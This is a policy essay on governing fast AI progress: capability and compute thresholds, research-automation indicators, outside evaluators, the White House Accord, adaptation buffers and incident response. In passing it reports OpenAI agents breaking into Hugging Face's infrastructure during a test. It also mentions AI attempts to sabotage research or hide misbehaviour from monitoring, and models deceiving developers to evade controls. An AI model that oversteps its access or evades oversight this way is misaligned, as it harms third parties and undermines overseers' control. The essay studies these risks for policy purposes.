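The policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. That makes sense for an early warning, because by the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research behind them is months old. But outsiders find a forecast harder to check than a measurement, and Anthropic removed its forecasts for future models from METR's public report. The filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration they should bring, or when.

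Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages by 12 November. The clearest public answer to a question about safety came in a share prospectus, possibly because a false statement to investors can bring lawsuits and penalties.

### After the threshold

Under its old policy, Anthropic would have had to stop unless the matching safeguards were ready. Under the new one, once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report on such models. The planned safeguards and the two conditional promises to delay also apply.

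At least one of those safeguards was ready in time. Anthropic had planned to have an internal system by January 2027 that would match or outdo everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find ways around its biological weapons filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete on 6 October. The company assessed itself, but against a stated standard, using bounties that ran from April to September. Defenders of these policies see such deadlines as the policies' main benefit, because deadlines make several parts of a company work on a problem that would otherwise lose out to commercial priorities.

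The delay in training is harder to interpret. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced steps that went beyond what the policy required. Amodei said that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that more than 100 additional employees were moving to safety projects and that the company had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its systems.

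Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can confirm when training starts, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. It also points out that the prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The decision to delay therefore came before the formal finding about the threshold and can't have been a response to it. The delay still counts against the view that a company will never slow down without a binding pledge, although six weeks is a modest test of that view.

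### What sets off a legal duty

Legislators could have written capability thresholds into law, but they mostly chose things that are easier to count.

| Law | What sets off the duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations of training compute, or designation by the European Commission | Test the model, reduce its most serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
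| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations; stricter duties above $500 million in annual revenue; an incident | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same computing and revenue figures; an incident | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident |

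An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Developers know roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts, but no one can test a model until it exists. More training compute has also tended to produce more capable models, and investigators can check the number of operations against records of chips and electricity.

A computing threshold also spares small developers. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, runs at 40% of that speed in practice and costs $2 an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, while a run of 10²⁵ costs about $14 million. Few universities or start-ups spend that much on a model. A revenue threshold exempts small developers more directly, but it misses a well-funded company that has trained a very capable model but sells little.

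A trigger based on an incident doesn't require a forecast, but the harm has often happened by then, and which incidents count depends on the definition. In California, the loss of control of a frontier model is a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would have to qualify another way, for example under the clause on models that deceive their developers to get around controls.

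California's law uses capability thresholds indirectly. A large developer must publish a framework that includes the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for breaking that framework. The developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The fines make voluntary policies partly enforceable, but they also give companies a reason to promise less.

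The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models by demanding information, testing models itself, and ordering a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### More ability from the same computing power

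A fixed number of operations represents more ability every year. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold annually, an ability that first needed C operations can escape a threshold of T operations after

ln(C/T) / ln 3 years.

An ability that first appears at ten times the threshold would fall below it in 2.1 years, or in one year at the faster estimate of a tenfold yearly improvement. Large companies would usually still be covered because of their biggest models, so the gap matters most for new developers and for small models that anyone can download.

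Developers can also improve a model without adding to its training compute. Bengio and colleagues noted that the gains of 2025 came largely without bigger training runs, which they thought had consequences for governance. Both the EU and California count the compute used in later training, including reinforcement learning, so moving compute from one stage of training to another doesn't lower the total. But they don't count the time a finished model spends reasoning about a question, the software around it, or the number of copies that work together, all of which can improve its results.

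The same fixed threshold will also cover too many models, because as chips get cheaper, models that are ordinary by the standards of their time will pass 10²⁵ operations. The EU law provides ways to correct both errors. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite the compute, and the Commission can change the threshold or designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users. California's technology department must recommend updates every year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

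Both errors matter less because these laws use compute mainly to decide who has to test and report, not which models to ban. But a regulator still can't assume that every model below the compute threshold is safe.

### When a test can't rule an ability out

Thresholds should leave time to prepare. Anthropic's first policy therefore called for tests with a safety margin, which would give warning when a model had one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. If it grows ninefold a year, Anthropic's example of a normal rate, the margin lasts about ten months. If progress is twice as fast, the margin lasts about five months.

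The company never had a reliable way to establish the margin. In October 2024 it admitted that its tests in one field had not been designed to measure it, and that its methods could not confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold. The revised policy it published that month instead required an affirmative argument that a model was far enough from the threshold, but this also became harder to make as models improved.

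A company can treat a capability threshold as crossed whenever it can't show otherwise. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex, and several companies did it in 2025 when they couldn't rule out that their models might help with biological weapons. The rule works well when the safeguard is a filter or extra monitoring, because an unnecessary filter does fairly little harm. It is much harder to follow when the safeguard is to stop training, because uncertain test results would then halt work for months at a time, and managers have a strong incentive to interpret the evidence as reassuring.

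Anthropic suggests in its policy that adding earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards would partly remedy this. A doubling of progress is a large change to detect in one step. If the policy had required tighter monitoring at a factor of 1.3 and tighter security at 1.6, the dispute over 1.97 would have mattered less. Anthropic did something similar in late 2025, when it promised to report on the risk of sabotage by every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

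Self-assessment makes all these problems worse, though developers know far more about their models than anyone else. Anthropic shares the full Risk Report with at least 200 employees and has a channel for anonymous complaints about breaches of the policy. These measures help prevent concealment, but they help less when the evidence is ambiguous and the people interpreting it, including the staff, own shares in the company.

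### Limits that apply to everyone

If competition weakens company policies, the obvious remedy is a limit that all developers share. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such a limit on 22 November. Developers would agree not to pass a certain point until researchers could better understand and monitor AI behaviour, though according to the article Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

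Pachocki would set the limit partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. A perplexity of two means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for the logarithm of perplexity on its own code: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

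Perplexity is a better measure than training compute because it also reflects better algorithms and data. But like compute, it misses what a model gains from reasoning at length. It is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's. If two models predict a passage equally well, each has the same total loss, say 100. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.67. The second model would appear to be past Pachocki's window although it is no better. Measuring the loss per character would fix this, but the companies would also have to test their models on the same text, and none of the models could have been trained on it.

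Mathur reports that Amodei has proposed laws that would require companies to assess the risks before they train or internally deploy a new frontier model, and would let regulators block the training or deployment if the risks were unacceptable. Amodei also wants a waiting period before a new model can help build the next one. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety work, and Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

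A waiting period doesn't depend on any test of danger, so it avoids disputes like the one over 1.97. How much it slows research depends on how often new models appear. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, roughly one every six weeks. With a 14-day wait, its researchers could use the newest model for about two thirds of the time before the next one arrived. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, they would always use a model one or two generations old. The company would still decide which research counts as safety work, and a regulator would need access to its internal records to check.

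## What has to be built in advance

A capability trigger is useful only if someone notices that a model has reached it, checks the developer's claims and can respond in time. That takes trained evaluators, reporting systems, secure hospital networks and officials who know what they are allowed to do. A government can't build these in the week after an alarm, and some take years.

### Indicators of automated research

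The public learns about the automation of AI research almost entirely from companies' "patchy, voluntary releases", according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators that would provide more information. Some are test results, but most describe what happens inside a company.

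Chan and colleagues are particularly concerned about the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Suppose that agents quadruple the amount of code a company writes, while its reviewers, with help from AI, check twice as much as before. If the reviewers used to check 80% of the code, they now check 40%. Benchmark scores wouldn't reveal this, but some of the proposed indicators might:

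| Indicator | What a rise could mean | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing as a share of research spending | AI is doing more of the work | Chips may simply cost more |
| Actions that AI systems may take without human approval | More need for oversight | A permission doesn't show how often agents use it |
| AI's part in major decisions, such as starting a training run | More automation, with more at stake | Staff may play down AI's role |
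| Defects in work that AI produced | Reviewers are falling behind | Companies may define defects differently |
| Attempts by AI systems to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | More need for oversight | Successful attempts may go unnoticed |

The indicators are more useful together. In one proposed experiment, testers tell an AI system to sabotage research and count how often the company's monitoring catches it. If the monitoring catches 30% of these staged attempts and also catches six real ones, the total number of real attempts may be about 20. That estimate is rough, because an AI system acting without instructions may be easier or harder to catch.

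Companies already have records of their spending and could probably report them within months at little cost. Tracing defects to AI-written work requires new software and much more effort. OpenAI already publishes some similar figures. In September, it said that high-level planning made up only a minimal share of what its agents wrote, and that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. In November, it added measures of how researchers spend their time and how agent use compares with the cost of human labour. But as long as reporting is voluntary, a company can change a definition or stop publishing when the figures become awkward.

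The main objection is that some indicators would reveal a company's strategy to its competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report these to governments in confidence, perhaps with only industry averages published. But an average can hide the change officials are looking for. If one of six companies doubles its pace and the others don't change, the average rises by only 17%. Officials would need each company's figures even if the public saw only the average.

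### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in four days before OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible. A good incident reporting system would have let other developers check for the same behaviour as soon as either company understood it. Chan and colleagues want each record to include what the AI system attempted, how much autonomy it had, how the company caught it, and whether it seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. Without the last item, a count of incidents would combine misunderstandings with deliberate disobedience.

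California already requires reports of critical incidents, and New York will require them from January. The laws don't by themselves create an office with enough technical staff to understand a report and warn the people at risk. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argued in 2025 that if a company learns its model can explain new ways to make a biological weapon, biosecurity experts and officials must hear about it immediately. That spring, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information about the model's safety tests.

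Whistleblowers can report what a company leaves out. California's law bars companies from retaliating against employees who work on the most serious risks and report a danger. Such protection costs little and is useful however fast AI improves. Companies worry that it could expose trade secrets or encourage unfounded complaints. A confidential channel to a regulator reduces the risk to trade secrets, but the regulator still needs people who can tell a serious warning from a grievance.

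### Inspectors and what they may publish

In October 2026 Anthropic let six METR employees work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models are off limits. Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators:

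| Level | What evaluators can examine | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First, used by the biosecurity group SecureBio | A narrow question | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More internal information | Findings without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third, used by METR | Roughly what an employee can see | Much the same as at the second level |

At the upper two levels, evaluators can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it hides. That might matter in cases like METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research, which was heavily redacted. Anthropic had agreed to that assessment earlier, under separate terms. METR responded to the redactions by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

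If METR publicly called a redaction unjustified, readers still couldn't judge for themselves. An official with no stake in the company could read the redacted and unredacted versions and rule on the disputed passages. The official would need technical training and secure facilities, so the government would have to set up the post before the first dispute.

Skilled evaluators are also scarce. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in an interview that it has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised (recounted in Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*). Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess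 AI risks*). Six is still far better than none, particularly if they choose what to look at. But if six companies each wanted a team that size, they would need 36 people. Anthropic and OpenAI also currently choose their own evaluators.

Government testers don't depend on a company's invitation in the same way, but they need time with a model before its release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in June asking developers for a month of early access. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, and PPC Land reports that Trump delayed signing it after the industry objected. Thirty days is enough for automated tests and some expert attacks, but not for the laboratory trial with beginners, which took eight weeks and would have fitted within the original 90 days.

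Critics have two good objections to reviewing models before release. Lawfare argues that a process with unclear standards and contested legal authority is unlikely to make anyone safer, and that a company could pass it by having good relations with the government. It also notes that some of the most serious risks may come from models that companies use internally. A review before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test.

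### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a single page. The companies promised to monitor models during training and use, have an internal team confirm that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee review the audits and make sure problems get fixed.

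Those checks are sensible, and they cover internal use, which a review before release misses. But Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and doesn't appear to cover the rest of the industry. Trump called it "morally binding". California can fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, and the European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model. Those powers apply to any developer that meets the legal tests, including one that would never have joined the Accord.

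Voluntary promises should at least be quicker than laws. In this case the first two months produced mainly new bodies and meetings. Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days, and at the end of the month it met to discuss how existing liability laws might apply to AI companies. On 3 December, officials met the signatories and set the first dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

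| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for controlling where models can go |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold the first compliance review by a board committee |

The second date is 124 days after the signing. If the companies meet it, they will have built the outline of a system quickly, but the dates don't show how thorough the audits will be. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a rule that required them, but the question is fair because a single page leaves little room to define a competent auditor or a failed audit.

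The White House is considering whether to make the Accord legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US consumer protection agency and is a vice chair of the new force, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. A $5 million audit is a small expense for Google but could ruin a start-up. Exempting small developers would reduce that problem but, like California's revenue threshold, could miss a very capable model.

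### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that trying to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading can work for only a short time, because reproducing a given capability gets cheaper every year. At the rates of improvement that erode legal compute thresholds, a capability that first cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million two to four years later. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

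She proposes using the delay instead. An adaptation buffer is the time between the first appearance of a capability at the frontier and its wide availability, when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Good forecasts lengthen it, because defenders can start before the capability appears. If L is the lag between the frontier and open models, and w is the warning that defenders get beforehand, a measure that takes time T is ready when

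T ≤ w + L

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the frontier by about four months. The table shows how much earlier warning would have to come for different measures if the lag were two, four or twelve months. The times for patching and procurement are assumptions, and the other two are based on the histories of actual laws.

| Measure | Time it takes | Warning needed, 2-month lag | 4-month lag | 12-month lag |
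|---|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign to patch critical systems | 6 months | 4 months | 2 months | None |
| Buying and installing a new security system | 18 months | 16 months | 14 months | 6 months |
| California's SB 53, from introduction to taking effect | 12 months | 10 months | 8 months | None |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement against general-purpose models | 64 months | 62 months | 60 months | 52 months |

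With a four-month lag and no earlier warning, none of these measures would be ready in time. The US order's month of early access would extend the time available to about five months, if a company provides it and officials pass on what they learn. The earlier draft would have extended it to seven, enough for the patching campaign. Even the longest plausible lag is too short to pass a law like the EU's from scratch, so legislators have to write the general powers beforehand and leave the details to a regulator.

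Even six months is optimistic for patching. Microsoft published a fix about two months before the WannaCry ransomware spread in May 2017, but the attack still disrupted hospitals across England. Installing a fix on old machines that a hospital can't easily switch off can take longer than finding the flaw and writing the fix, and AI helps less with installation.

### How uncertain is the lag?

The four-month figure is an average over general ability, and the lag for a particular dangerous ability could be very different. Open models may catch up sooner on checkable tasks such as hacking, where any developer can train with automatic rewards. They may also do better on familiar benchmarks than in real use, which would make the true lag longer. Defenders would gain time if a developer told them what a model could do before releasing it, since the developer may have had it internally for months.

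How soon someone can use a new AI ability also depends on the hardware they plan to run it on. A criminal group that can rent servers may be able to use a large open model on the day it is released. Someone who wants to run the same ability privately on a home computer has to wait longer. Toner estimates that an ability that first needs a world-class computing cluster can usually run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Defenders worried about organised crime should plan for use from the day of release.

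The buffer can disappear altogether. Thieves who copy a frontier model's weights don't have to wait for an open model to match it. Toner also warns that a new technique could suddenly make existing public models much better at hacking. A plan that needs a full four months could therefore fail, so defenders should start with whatever protects the most people soonest.

Faster progress causes another problem even if the lag stays at four months. Suppose one agency handles every new threat and needs six months for each. If a new threat appears every year, the agency is idle half the time, but if one appears every four months, its backlog grows by one threat a year. Toner concedes that if several threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she wouldn't "particularly like our chances". She doesn't apply the strategy to AI systems that escape human control, because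 people have little experience of adapting to that.

### Defences that don't depend on who has the model

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a case for adaptation that resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability that has already spread to a given extent.

In cybersecurity, the most direct method is to let defenders use a new model first. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic did this with Mythos in 2026, first giving access only to trusted partners such as large technology companies and banks, then adding another 150 organisations in June. The June order also set up a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity. However, the banks and technology companies given early access already have some of the best security teams. A small water company may not have anyone who could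 use the model, so it needs money and staff more than access.

For biological threats, Toner lists screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens. She presents this list as a sketch because she isn't a biosecurity expert. These measures differ greatly in lead time. A government can buy masks in months if factories have spare capacity, while a universal flu vaccine might take many years and could fail. Screening helps only if most suppliers take part, since an attacker will look for one that doesn't.

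The main objection to these defences is about who pays for them. A hospital that pays for better security gets only part of the benefit, and a successful defence is hard to see, so budgets tend to shrink when nothing goes wrong. Governments would need to commit funding for several years, or the defences will decay before anyone needs them.

### Who can stop a system, and how quickly

The Hugging Face attack was an unplanned test of OpenAI's ability to respond to an incident. On 20 July, the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. That same day, it shut down the service that runs the isolated workspaces used in training, and it later restored the service with much tighter restrictions. The shutdown came nine days after the attack began. In this case, OpenAI had the authority it needed to act quickly but lacked the means to detect the attack sooner.

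A US official who learned that a company's AI agents were attacking hospitals would depend largely on the company's cooperation or on general laws, such as those against hacking. The official would need to know in advance whom to call, what evidence would justify an order, and which services would fail if the company switched its models off. Knowing which services would fail becomes more important as hospitals and banks come to rely on the same models.

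Exercises find such gaps cheaply. A two-day exercise for 50 people costs about $100,000, plus preparation, if their time is worth $1,000 a day. The US cybersecurity agency held two exercises on AI incidents with companies in 2024 and used the lessons to write a guide to sharing information about attacks. Much more is known about exercises for other emergencies. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise simulating an influenza pandemic. The draft report on it found that agencies were unsure of their roles and that the country couldn't make enough protective equipment. Both problems appeared again when Covid-19 arrived a few months later.

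That exercise identified the problems, but nobody fixed them in time, so a plan for AI exercises should include money for fixing the problems they find. The exercises should also use ambiguous evidence, because officials will find it easy to act if an AI system announces that it is taking over. They would learn more from a scenario in which a company estimates that its research has sped up by a factor of 1.97, the limit is two, and half the supporting evidence is confidential.

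### Channels between rivals

In September 2026, Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on AI, including a channel for incidents. If several hundred AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese company, the victim couldn't easily tell an accident from an attack by the US government. A quick explanation might prevent retaliation, if the other side believed it. Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, so such a channel can be quick and cheap to build, but it doesn't limit what either country develops.

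Amodei's proposals for slowing frontier AI development go further. In an essay of 12 September, quoted by KSL, he urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He also wanted outside evaluators inside companies, coordination between developers and cooperation between governments. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already called for a voluntary slowdown and compulsory safety rules. Altman endorsed Pachocki's November proposal for common limits.

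Any such agreement has to account for how easily computing power can be redirected. In August, OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra to more secure environments. Over the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%, but those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction probably made OpenAI safer, because the riskiest model got less use. But an inspector who checked only Astra would have seen a large drop in training, even though training overall hardly fell.

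To verify a slowdown, inspectors would therefore need to see how a company divides all its computing power, which is one of the indicators Chan and colleagues propose. If the slowdown were agreed between countries, inspectors would also have to find the chips. Toner thinks finding them is more realistic at the frontier, where training may take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, than for small machines in basements. She thinks features built into the chips might be a way to verify an agreement between the United States and China, but says they need much more technical work.

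Kapoor and Narayanan note in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that controlling nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It took this much even though inspectors had a scarce material to track. An agreement on AI might need less, especially if it lasted only a few years, but nobody could negotiate and verify it within a four-month buffer.

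A slowdown that leaves out the followers also shortens their lag behind the leaders. If the leading companies stop for two months and open developers keep going at the same pace, the lag falls from four months to two. The pause may still be worthwhile if the danger comes from the frontier models themselves, but it gives defenders no extra time against criminals with open models. The lag would shrink less if open developers depend heavily on copying the leaders. How much they do is hard to know before a pause, which is a reason for Amodei and Pachocki to seek limits that cover everyone.

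The Democrats' victories in the November midterm elections could bring new attempts at AI safety rules in the United States, The Straits Times reports, but Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development. Foreign governments may hesitate to accept limits on their own developers until they know whether the United States can restrict its own.

### What to build first

Some of these capacities are worth having at almost any pace of AI progress. The table starts with those whose benefits are most certain and where being wrong would do the least harm.

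| Measure | Likely lead time | Benefit if progress is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and whistleblower channels | Months where a law exists | Fewer repeated failures in ordinary products |
| Patching, outbreak monitoring and DNA screening | Months to several years | Protection from existing criminals and natural disease |
| Exercises and an international incident channel | Months | Practice for other emergencies |
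| Basic indicators of research automation | Months | Evidence that stricter rules aren't needed |
| Training independent evaluators | A year or more | More reliable tests of the AI that people already use |

Basic indicators may be more useful to sceptics than they seem. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that progress will be gradual, regular figures from every company would be the best way to show it.

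Other measures are worthwhile mainly if progress is fast. Of these, permanent teams of evaluators inside each company come first, because a company can end the arrangement and the evaluators can move to other work. Legal power to halt training or internal use should come next, with a high standard of evidence for using it, since an unjustified halt could delay a company by months. A verified international limit comes last because it would take the longest to arrange, have the greatest downside if progress turned out to be slow, and be the hardest to undo.

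Verifying a limit on AI development requires tamper-resistant chips and tested inspection methods that don't yet exist. Governments can pay for research on both now without agreeing to any limit. If they wait until fast progress is obvious, they may agree on a limit and have no way to check compliance.
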